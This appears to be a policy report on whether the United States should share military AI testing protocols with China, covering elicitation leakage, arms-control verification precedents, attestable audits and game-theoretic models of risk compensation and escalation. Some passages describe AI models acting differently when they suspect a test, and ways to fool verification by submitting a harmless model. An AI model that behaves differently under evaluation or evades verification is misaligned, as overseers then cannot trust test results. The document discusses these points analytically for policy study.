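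A military hacker can use a tester's settings unchanged. If Chinese operators had been stopping their model after a million tokens, they would learn from the protocol that running it longer gets better results, and could do so without retraining anything. How long such an advantage lasts depends on how quickly others find the same trick. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which once improved performance on many tasks and is now part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

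Testing software can also contain elicitation techniques. Bucknall and colleagues think cooperating on such software would probably avoid the risks of sharing the methods themselves. But the summarizing technique that McFadyen and colleagues used is built into Inspect as a default. That technique is public, so sharing it with China would add nothing. A government that shared its private testing software, however, would have to check it for similar techniques.

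The sharer could leave out elicitation, the most sensitive part of the protocol, but then the test might give false assurance. A model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a large one, and McFadyen and colleagues found that low budgets can understate newer models' capabilities more than older ones'. As a compromise, the protocol could require testers to use the best techniques they have and keep raising the budget until the score stops rising, without describing the techniques. The recipient would then have to find its own, and the quality of its test would depend on its skill.

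The score also helps, because it gives developers a target. One of the British institute's tests is a simulated network attack with 32 milestones. A team whose model reaches milestone 12 one week and 15 the next knows that its latest change worked. In many hacking tests, software can check success automatically, so developers can also use the check as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat whatever earns rewards. How much this helps China depends on whether it could build such simulated networks itself. A country with an experienced hacking force probably can, though it might take longer to make them as realistic.

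A protocol's pass mark mostly reveals information about the country that shares it. If the protocol rates a model as dangerous once it can get past a certain kind of defense, China can infer that the United States relies on that defense and assumes weaker ones can already be breached. The protocol's omissions may also be informative. A conspicuous lack of tasks on power grids, for example, could mean that American officials don't want to discuss grids. This risk remains even if China's own testing is excellent. The two sides could reduce it by setting the mark together, using invented networks that resemble neither country's real ones.

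### Test results as a guide to defeating a weapon

A state that shares results for its own weapons takes a larger risk. Imagine a navy whose drones recognize a warship on 95 percent of passes in clear weather but on only 20 percent in light haze. If the passes are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that an enemy ship escapes three of them is

$$(1-p)^3$$

This is about one in 8,000 in clear weather and 51 percent in light haze. A captain who has seen the results will wait for light haze. If the navy publishes only an average, weighted by how often each kind of weather occurs, the captain learns that the drones are fairly good overall but not which weather they perform badly in.

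Results like these reveal more about a neural network than about an ordinary sensor. Enemy engineers can use physics to work out how fog weakens a camera's view, but they can't use it to predict that a particular network fails in light haze. The navy itself may have needed thousands of trials to discover that failure.

Even a test result that sounds purely humanitarian can help an enemy. As with Patriot's criteria for missiles, a stricter threshold for reporting a warship protects more fishing boats but misses more warships. If the navy announces that its drones almost never mistake a fishing boat for a warship, an enemy may suspect a strict threshold and disguise warships as trawlers. The enemy would only be guessing, because the low error rate could also come from a better network, which makes fewer errors of both kinds.

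A test result that reveals a weakness exposes the system only until the owner fixes that weakness. A navy can retrain its network, confirm that it now copes with light haze, and only then disclose the old results. The Department of Defense warns that rapid changes to AI systems make it harder to generalize from particular tests, which is as true for an enemy as for the owner. A camera's resolution or an engine's range, however, stays the same until someone replaces the hardware. Results about repaired software faults are therefore among the safer ones to share, provided the repair worked.

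### Measuring nuclear tests at each other's sites

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified the treaty by 1988 because they disagreed about how to verify the limit. That year they tried to settle the disagreement with the Joint Verification Experiment. White House statements at the Reagan Library (1988) describe a plan for one explosion in Nevada in August and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan in September, with scientists from both countries measuring each.

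The American method used a cable in a hole roughly 50 feet from the one that held the bomb. According to *Test ban compliance*, a recorder measured the speed of the shock wave as it crushed and short-circuited the cable. A more powerful bomb produces a faster shock wave, so the speed gave an estimate of the explosion's energy, or yield. The visitors learned whether the bomb was within the limit without having to see how it worked.

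The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* recounts that both teams also brought their own equipment, so neither had to trust the other's readings. The comparison led to an agreed verification procedure, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. The center's *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the experiment as the first chance for American and Soviet weapons scientists to work together, some years before the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s.

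People at the time disagreed about how much the method exposed. In September 1988 the White House said the experiments had demonstrated its "nonintrusiveness" (Reagan Library, 1988). But *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* rates such methods as more intrusive than seismic ones. Hydrodynamic methods bring foreigners close to a rival's bomb to drill next to it, while seismic methods can detect the explosion's vibrations from another country.

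The hosts still kept many secrets. Soviet scientists were already working at the Nevada site when the United States set off two other devices there in June. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported that the exact size of each was classified. The hosts also risked embarrassment. Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, sat in the control room with seven leading Soviet scientists, worrying that the bomb would fizzle and wondering what that would do to the American deterrent, according to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever*. A host with the same fear might show its guests only an easy test.

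The closest equivalent for AI would be a joint trial of test methods on a model that neither military uses. American and Chinese teams could each test the same openly available model for hacking skill or for mistakes about ships, then compare scores. Since scores depend heavily on how testers run a model, the teams would probably get different scores and have to find out why. Neither team would expose a weapon, but each would reveal some of its skill at drawing out a model's abilities, and would have to decide how much of that skill to show.

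### Limiting what a visitor can see

The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Bucknall and colleagues describe how it protected the country being observed. The aircraft could carry only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance, and the host could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. Limits like these may let a visitor see that tanks have moved toward a border but not how the tanks work. Despite these protections, wider political disputes led the United States to leave the treaty in 2020 and Russia to leave in 2021.

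An AI test can have a limited resolution too. The host might tell visitors only whether a network passed under each condition, without giving error rates. But that is not enough if the visitors choose the conditions. Suppose the network fails when visibility drops below some value between 0 and 20 kilometers. The visitors can ask for a trial at 10 kilometers, then at 5 or 15 depending on the answer, and so on. After $n$ trials they know the limit to within

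$$\frac{20}{2^n} \text{ kilometers}$$

Seven trials narrow it down to about 160 meters. Networks often have several weak spots rather than a single limit, so finding them all would take more trials, but even one is useful to an enemy. The host therefore needs to fix the conditions and number of trials, as well as the detail of the answers. It should also inspect any test software the visitors bring, as an Open Skies host could inspect the aircraft.

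### What a visitor to an AI test could learn

If Chinese officers watched an American drone trial at sea, some of what they learned would be out of date after the next software update.

| What the visitors want to know | What the trial shows | After a software update |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's speed and sensors | A good deal | Mostly still true |
| How the hosts look for failures | Some of it, from their choice of trials | Mostly still true |
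| Whether the drone turns back at a boundary | Yes, in the trials they watch | May have changed |
| Whether it mistakes fishing boats for warships | Partly, for the conditions tested | May have changed |
| How it behaves when nobody is testing it | Little | Little |

A visit could give China information that reassures it about accidents, but that information can be out of date within a day. The lasting information the United States would give away would mostly help China fight the drone or copy the tests.

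Missiles were easier to inspect than AI systems are. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had the same first stage. Inspectors could tell them apart by their neutron radiation, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains, and a software update could not turn one into the other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal harmful behavior in advance. Research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

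A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. In some safety evaluations that CNAS cites, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more. A simple ship-recognition network can't suspect a test, but its owner could program the drone to be more cautious near the test range. Help Net Security compares the problem to malware that stays inactive until it has left the researcher's test machine.

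Visits are more useful when the host makes narrow claims. Richard and colleagues suggest that testers limit their conclusions to a bounded mission and state when the evidence expires. An American host could say that a certain version of the software turned back at the boundary in 200 out of 200 trials under specified weather conditions, and that the result holds for six months or until the next update. China would still have to trust the Americans to announce any update.

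### Proving a result without showing the system

Cryptography offers a partial answer to both problems, the exposure and the later change of software. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that tests a model without letting the tester see the model or the developer see the test. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. A test works as follows:

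1. The tester and a regulator agree on the test software and the questions.
2. The developer encrypts the model, the tester encrypts the test, and both load their files into the sealed area.
3. The test runs there and produces a single overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the result to a fingerprint of the model and of the test. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different code.
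5. A user who later runs the model in another sealed area can check that its fingerprint matches.

The prototype worked, but slowly. Schnabl and colleagues tested it with a small model, a compressed version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the full-precision version on an ordinary AI chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Much of the overhead comes from using general-purpose processors, and the team expects that AI chips with sealed areas could reduce the cost to about five times normal.

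Both sides must also trust the company that makes the sealed hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Neither China nor the United States is likely to trust a company from the other country with a military model. They could repeat the test on hardware from several makers, so that each side needs to trust only one of them to believe the result. But this increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one maker's hardware is enough to expose the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that if existing AI hardware has flaws that can't be repaired, it may take years before states can be confident that the right model was tested and that nothing leaked.

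A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the model or its inputs, so there would be no need to trust the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that these proofs still take far too much computing for language models with tens of billions of weights. They might be more practical for a small ship-recognition network.

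Proofs of this kind cannot show that the tested model is the one the military uses. A state could submit a harmless model and keep a more dangerous one for operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using intelligence agencies to look for signs of a stronger model in use, but notes that one used for hacking or AI research could be hard to spot. A drone on patrol could in principle prove which software it was running, but its owner would have to equip it with suitable hardware and let a rival check.

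The same technique could let a state share a test without revealing its contents. China could load its own model into the sealed area along with an encrypted American test and receive only a score. The score would show that the model is dangerous without revealing the questions or elicitation techniques. The two governments would have to limit the number of attempts, since a developer who could retest after every change could still use the score as a training target. A score alone would also be less useful for fixing the model than the full test. China would have to run foreign code it could not read alongside one of its most sensitive models. In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, a regulator inspects the test first, but the United States and China share no regulator.

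Fingerprints might be most useful after an accident. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use one in court to prove that the car was running the audited model when it crashed. Similarly, a navy whose drone had fired on a foreign ship could support its claim of a malfunction by showing that the drone was running a version with a fault the navy had already disclosed. This could not prove that nobody had ordered the attack.

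## Whether a rival with safer systems takes more risks

A state might share a good test without exposing its own weak spots and still be no safer, because the rival may take more risks once it trusts its systems more. A navy that trusts its drones has a reason to send out more of them or send them closer to foreign ships. The argument for sharing depends on the rival not cancelling out the safety gain this way. Most of the data on this effect, called risk compensation, come from road traffic.

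### Drivers with seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the effects of these rules in 1975. His most confident finding, reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He proposed that drivers have a demand for risk, so better-protected drivers take less care, and that the resulting deaths among people outside cars offset any lives the rules saved inside them.

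If Peltzman was right that drivers took more risks in safer cars, pedestrians bore the extra danger without getting any of the protection. A state that helps its rival test drones could be in a similar position, because the rival decides how many drones to send out and the helping state's ships are exposed to them.

Later studies mostly found that the rules did save lives. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited research that found seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the devices' protective effect seemed much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no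 compensation.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use from every US jurisdiction. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by much less than the federal safety agency had estimated. They also checked whether belt use led to riskier driving by examining deaths among people outside the car, and found no significant evidence that it did. FORRT, under the same title, lists a 2023 replication as successful. The replication linked stricter belt laws to 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among occupants.

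The question isn't fully settled. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests of car safety policies had found some extra risk-taking by drivers, but that these tests used national or state totals, which can't show how individual drivers responded. On the whole, extra risk-taking on roads seems to offset part of the safety benefit, but rarely all of it.

Armed forces may compensate for safer equipment more than drivers do. A navy with better drones can buy many more of them, while a driver with better brakes usually keeps the same car and the same commute. Drivers also aren't usually competing with each other. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying AI competition, considers the main difference between AI and seat belts to be that AI competitors take on extra risk to beat each other.

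### Locks and missiles on alert

Some American officials raised the same objection to helping the Soviet Union lock its nuclear weapons. They feared that locks would make Soviet leaders feel able to keep their missiles on full alert. A lock reduces the risk of an unauthorized launch, but it doesn't stop a mistaken order from the top, and a missile that is ready to fire leaves less time to discover the mistake.

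The political scientist Peter Feaver has argued that a rival's weapons are better left disassembled. If a warhead's parts are in separate buildings, nobody can steal a working bomb or fire one in a panic. A lock on the warhead might persuade the owner to put the parts together. In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, Feaver and Niou (1996) built a formal model of whether the United States should condemn, attack or assist a new nuclear state. They start from a side effect of export controls: a country determined to build a bomb without access to critical materials is more likely to end up with an unsafe arsenal.

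The objection has some historical support, since locks encouraged American commanders to spread their weapons over more sites. But Soviet forces became more ready to fire in the late 1960s for other reasons, apparently before they had comparable locks, and locks would have made those forces safer at that point.

### How much extra deployment cancels the gain

Suppose a navy sends out drones on $N$ patrols a year and each patrol has a small chance $a$ of a dangerous accident, so that it expects $aN$ accidents. Testing cuts the chance per patrol by a share $r$. Because the drones are now safer, the navy increases its patrols by a share $k$. It should then expect

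$$a(1-r) \times N(1+k)$$

accidents. This is fewer than before only if

$$(1-r)(1+k) < 1, \quad \text{which means} \quad k < \frac{r}{1-r}$$

For example, a navy that runs 1,000 patrols a year and has one dangerous accident per 500 patrols expects two accidents a year. If testing cuts the accident rate by 40 percent, it expects 1.2. But if the navy then increases its patrols by two thirds, to about 1,667, it expects two accidents again, and at 2,000 patrols it expects 2.4.

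| Testing cuts accidents per patrol by | Growth in patrols that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 90% | 900% |

A rival that takes more risks can easily cancel out a small safety improvement but would struggle to cancel out a large one. A protocol that makes a network slightly better at recognizing fishing boats might do no good if it also persuades an admiral to order more patrols. If the protocol cut mistakes per patrol by 90 percent, the navy would have to run ten times as many patrols to make as many mistakes as before.

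$k$ should include only growth that the testing causes. If the navy was going to double its patrols anyway, the test reduced its accidents to 2.4 a year from the four it would otherwise have had. Someone who saw only the rise from two accidents a year to 2.4 would wrongly blame the test.

Feaver's advice also fits this condition. A disassembled weapon, like a drone kept in a hangar, has almost no chance of an accident. If a safety measure leads the rival to put either into service, deployment grows so much that no realistic safety improvement can offset it. Testing help is therefore safest for systems the rival already uses heavily.

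The condition assumes that the extra patrols are as dangerous as the old ones. If each is $s$ times as dangerous, perhaps because the navy now sends drones into disputed waters, the limit becomes

$$k < \frac{r}{s(1-r)}$$

If $r = 40\%$ and extra patrols are twice as dangerous, growth of one third cancels the gain. The limit is also lower if the sharer responds by sending out more drones. Suppose accidents happen when the two navies' drones meet, and meetings increase in proportion to the product of the two fleets' sizes. If both fleets grow by the same share, growth of 29 percent in each cancels a 40 percent improvement.

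### When better safety makes states less careful

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models how much risk two states would take in a race to be the first to use a new military technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and at level 3 the technology is perfectly safe. In each round a state can wait or deploy, and after each round it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. An all-out deployment uses the most capable version the state's knowledge allows. A state at level 2 can also deploy cautiously, using a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying all-out gives a state a better chance of winning than deploying cautiously, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides.

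Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. If there isn't, the winner loses nothing and the other state loses $e$, a number between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity. It measures how bad it is to lose to this particular rival. Because $e$ is below 1, both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and a cautious deployment has a 5 percent chance of disaster. When the model is solved with those settings for two states at level 2, the results are odd:

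- If an all-out deployment has a 22 percent chance of disaster, both states can settle on being cautious. The race then ends in disaster about 9 percent of the time.
- If safety research cuts the 22 percent to 19 percent, both deploy all-out, and the race ends in disaster about 20 percent of the time.
- If research cuts it to 6 percent, both still deploy all-out, but the chance of disaster falls to about 6 percent.

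The small improvement more than doubles the danger because it makes the reckless option just attractive enough for states to choose. The large improvement also leads them to choose it, but reduces the risk by more than that choice adds. Stafford and colleagues conclude that it can be better to delay sharing safety research until it can substantially reduce the risk. Another option is to share ways of making a weaker version safer, so that states choose it over the more powerful one.

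Compensation matters less between bitter enemies, because a military that already fields AI as fast as it can has little room to become more reckless. With enmity at 0.6, both states deploy all-out when the risk is 22 percent, so cutting the risk to 19 percent lowers the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 23 to about 20 percent. Hostility makes the race more dangerous overall, but it also makes small safety improvements more likely to help.

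The sudden jump from caution to recklessness occurs partly because states in this set-up choose among very few versions of the technology. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a smooth curve that gives the best performance a developer can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a developer can get the same performance with less risk. But competition pushes the developer along the new curve toward higher performance and more risk, which in some cases cancels the whole safety benefit.

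The movement toward higher performance stops at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where more performance is too expensive to be worth having. A navy might reach its boundary when it runs out of ships to launch drones from. Beyond that point, every safety improvement reduces risk. Improvements that work only on less capable systems also reduce risk, because they give developers no reason to choose a more powerful system.

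Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety breakthrough is highly unlikely to leave total risk higher than before. In this model, that result holds only if the improvement works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The smooth curve probably describes drone patrols better, because a navy can add them one at a time. The model with few options may suit a decision such as whether to let drones fire without human approval.

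*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, that supports the same basic mechanism. Two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same danger of disaster. They keep racing when the danger is low but cannot when it is high.

### Rivals that fall behind

Sharing can also change a race by helping the recipient catch up. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that is behind can deploy only technology it barely understands. It waits if it has little chance of winning that way, but takes the risk if it has a decent chance and losing would be very harmful. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish the race before its rival causes a disaster. Once the weaker state catches up, it can get the same performance from technology it understands better, which reduces the danger to both.

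For some ranges of the other settings, the outcome depends on enmity $e$ multiplied by the chance $p$ that the less advanced technology has any effect, good or bad. If $e \times p$ is no more than twice the disaster risk of a cautious deployment, both states wait until the technology is safe. Above that level, a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one until $e \times p$ passes a second, higher threshold, beyond which the uneven race is more dangerous.

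So testing help could lead a desperate and fairly capable rival to take fewer risks, but it could also draw a weak rival into the race. In this model, knowledge improves both performance and safety, so the result applies more to help with target recognition than to a coded lock.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them up and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more at once. After at least five rounds, and nine on average, the player in front won a prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game, with probability

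$$q = p_{\max} \times \frac{\text{rounds in which the player chose Unsafe}}{\text{all rounds}}$$

where $p_{\max}$ was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

If people compensate for lower risk, they should choose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk is 60 percent than when it is 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that the two groups would differ, but they found no difference, though there may have been one too small for the experiment to detect. The result is mildly encouraging for sharing safety protocols. If players make the same choices, lowering the maximum from 90 to 60 percent cuts a winner's chance of a setback by a third, and the players did not noticeably offset that gain by choosing Unsafe more often. People in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was not statistically significant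 in the main regressions.

In the analysis of 338 people, the opponent's behavior predicted choices better. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, as the paper's title states, but the evidence for this is weaker because the effect depended on the players' recent moves and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

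Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns are associations and do not prove cause. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a drone accident can kill people on the other side. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) says such results apply to real development only as far as the conditions match. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, while governments have staffs, allies and years to think.

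The researchers also simulated a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe did best. With a maximum of 90 percent, starting with Safe and then copying the opponent did best. The simulation therefore predicts risk compensation when the danger falls by a large amount, though it matched the human players best when the simulated players chose largely at random.

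If governments copy each other as the players did, how a country behaves may matter as much as the protocol it shares. A country that shares a test but doesn't run it on its own systems gives its rival a reason to skip it too.

### When rivals learn how capable the other is

Exchanging test results can reveal how far along each side is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask whether that makes a race safer. In their model, each state has a research ability $x$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety comes at the expense of performance, which is $x - s$. The chance that state 1 wins is

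$$\frac{e^{m(x_1 - s_1)}}{e^{m(x_1 - s_1)} + e^{m(x_2 - s_2)}}$$

where this $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. When it is low, luck matters a lot. When it is high, a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. The winner deploys the technology and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

When rival states learn each other's ability, they take fewer risks if the gap in ability is large, because the weaker one has little hope of winning and the stronger one has little fear of losing. If the gap is small, they cut back on safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is its lead in ability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.45 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If its lead is only 0.09, it chooses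 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster if it wins.

Averaged over all possible pairs of states, openness is usually safer than secrecy. With the settings from one example, it is more dangerous only when $m$ is above about 6. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that hidden capabilities make it harder for competitors to hold back.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles to its own 40. Accurate figures might have prevented that race. With Sputnik, the first satellite, accurate information sped up a race instead. Its launch in October 1957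 showed what the Soviet Union could do, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its program and launched a satellite four months later.

These cases show that the theory is plausible but do not test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as examples. The model also treats information as something states either have or lack, while a real government decides what to reveal and may exaggerate, as Khrushchev did. Still, the model suggests being careful with test results when two rivals are close and both believe a small lead will decide everything. Sharing a testing protocol without results avoids most of this problem.

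Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's systems can cause a disaster too. Each state then spends less on safety, because it bears the full burden of its own precautions while part of the benefit depends on what the other state does. Two navies with drones at sea are in this situation. A free testing protocol makes precautions easier to take, but each state is still tempted to leave them to the other.

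### Trading knowledge for restraint

A power that shares its testing protocols could ask its rival to limit deployment in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some discoveries and the weaker state agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, those countries promise not to build nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries can build them and only nine have, though alliances and other pressures also played a part.

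In the model, the leader can get the weaker state to stop racing by sharing knowledge, even where paying it would fail. If the leader pays once, the weaker state can take the money and go on racing. If the payments are yearly, the leader will stop making them once it is so far ahead that the weaker state is no longer a threat. The weaker state foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the weaker state close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its promise. The bargain can work even if neither side can fully observe the other's actions.

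When winning is very valuable, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. A state that is far behind cannot force the leader to make a deal, and one that is almost level presumably has too much hope of winning to give up.

A protocol's military value is the main objection to sharing it, but it is also why the recipient would accept limits in return. For drones, the sharer could offer a test that cuts accidents per patrol by 40 percent in return for a promise not to increase patrols in disputed waters by more than, say, 20 percent. If both sides kept the deal, accidents there would fall by at least 28 percent.

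Stafford and Trager's model fits a single protocol poorly, however, because the sharer cannot take it back. A series of updated tests, each shared after a period of restraint, would be closer to the continuing exchange they describe. They did not model spending on safety and left open how to measure the knowledge transferred. Some critics also argue that civilian nuclear assistance spread weapons technology, and help with testing could have a similar side effect.

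### Numbers nobody has measured

Several of these results reverse when a single number changes, and nobody knows the real value of that number for military AI. Stafford and colleagues chose enmity levels of 0.3 and 0.6 to illustrate how their model behaves and did not measure the hostility between any two countries. Nobody has measured decisiveness either, so an official cannot tell whether competition over naval drones is above or below the point where openness becomes dangerous.

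Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that whether cheaper computing power makes competitors safer depends on how spending turns into safety and performance. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it can raise or lower the danger, depending on the size of the market. A free testing protocol is a kind of extra resource, because engineers who would have designed tests can do other work.

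*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate. The model cannot yet represent sharing a testing protocol, because sharing changes the rival's learning rate.

Most of the models also assume a race that ends when one side succeeds and gains a large advantage. This might describe a race to build an AI far more capable than any other. It fits a ship-recognition network less well, because a navy that gets a better one six months late can still catch up. For this reason, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to take few safety risks when competing to build the next fighter jet or tank. If most military AI is like that, races over it should be less dangerous than the models suggest. But the states involved would also start out more cautious, which would leave them the most room for risk compensation.

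The most useful missing number is $k$, the growth in deployment that better testing causes. Armed forces could estimate it from their own records by comparing the change in a drone's flight hours after a good test report with the change for similar drones that had no new report. The result might not apply to a rival with different habits, but it would be better evidence than studies of drivers with seat belts.

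## How predictable systems affect the risk of unintended escalation

Most accidents between armed forces do not start wars. Whether one escalates depends on what the other side thinks happened, how it responds, and whether anyone can stop the fighting in time. More predictable systems can make accidents rarer and easier to interpret, but the effect depends on who can predict them.

### Predictable to the owner or to the rival

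A system is predictable to its owner if the owner knows what it will do, and to a rival if the rival can interpret its behavior correctly. Testing mainly helps the owner predict the system, while transparency mainly helps the rival interpret it.

Suppose a navy has tested an unmanned patrol boat for a year and knows that it always heads for the nearest sheltered water in a storm. One night, that water is a bay claimed by a neighboring country. To the navy, the boat is working perfectly, but the neighbor sees an armed vessel entering its waters in the dark. Horowitz and Scharre point out more generally in their CNAS paper that even when an autonomous system performs as intended, an adversary may not know whether any commander wanted what it did.

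The neighbor's coast guard may instead have noticed a fault that the navy doesn't know about, such as the boats veering toward shore whenever a certain harbor radar is on. The navy has never tested near that radar. Because the coast guard's officers recognize the veering as a fault, they hold their fire, which makes an incident less likely. However, the coast guard could also use the radar to lure a boat in and seize it.

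A government can also be open about a system it has not tested well. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a country could announce that its autonomous ships will fire back if anyone fires on them. If every country did the same and none of their ships fired first, the result could be stable. But if the software doesn't behave as announced, a rival that relies on the announcement may sail closer than it would have otherwise. Horowitz and Scharre have a similar worry about using lights, flags or radio signals to show how autonomous a vessel is, since a signal that others trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

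A state that shares a testing protocol helps its rival understand the rival's own boats. The sharing state does not learn to interpret how those boats behave unless the rival also reveals some test results or some of the rules the boats follow.

### From a malfunction to a war

An accident has to pass through several steps to become a war:

1. A system does something that no commander intended.
2. The other side takes it for a deliberate act.
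3. The other side responds with force.
4. The two governments fail to stop the exchange, because they have too little time or cannot reach each other or their own forces.

If there are $n$ accidents a year, and $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ are the chances that each later step follows from the one before, the expected number of accidental wars a year is

$$n \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4$$

With invented figures of two accidents a year and chances of 25, 20 and 10 percent, this comes to 0.01 wars a year, or an average of one every hundred years. Testing that cuts accidents by 40 percent would reduce the rate to 0.006. Transparency that cuts the chance of a misreading from 25 to 15 percent would reduce it by the same amount.

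No accident rate for AI in fielded military systems is public, so nobody outside the armed forces can replace these figures with real ones. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist. He uses "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which no country feels pressure to start or widen a war it does not want.

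Wargames provide some evidence on the third step. According to The Forge, an Australian defense website, Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players retaliated less aggressively for losing a drone than for losing a crewed aircraft. An accident in which one drone destroys another is therefore probably less likely to escalate than one that kills a crew.

The steps also affect each other, which reduces the benefit of testing. Suppose a government cannot tell accidental attacks from deliberate ones, and expects $A$ accidental attacks and $D$ deliberate ones over some period. After an attack, it should put the chance that somebody ordered it at

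$$\frac{D}{A + D}$$

If a rival's systems launch three accidental attacks for every deliberate one, the chance that a given attack was deliberate is 25 percent. If better testing cuts the accidents by two thirds, that chance rises to 50 percent, so each remaining accident is more likely to be mistaken for a deliberate attack. If the government's chance of retaliating equals its belief that the attack was deliberate, the number of accidents that provoke retaliation falls from 0.75 to 0.5 for every deliberate attack. This is a drop of one third, compared with the two-thirds drop in accidents.

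Testing always helps in this simple model, but it might not if governments retaliate only above some threshold of suspicion. A government that retaliates whenever it thinks an attack is at least as likely to be deliberate as accidental would have ignored all three accidents before the testing improved, but would retaliate for the one that remains. The sharer is especially likely to reason this way, because it knows how good the test is. It therefore has a reason to ask in return for help recognizing accidents, such as prompt notice of incidents or advance disclosure of known faults.

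### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

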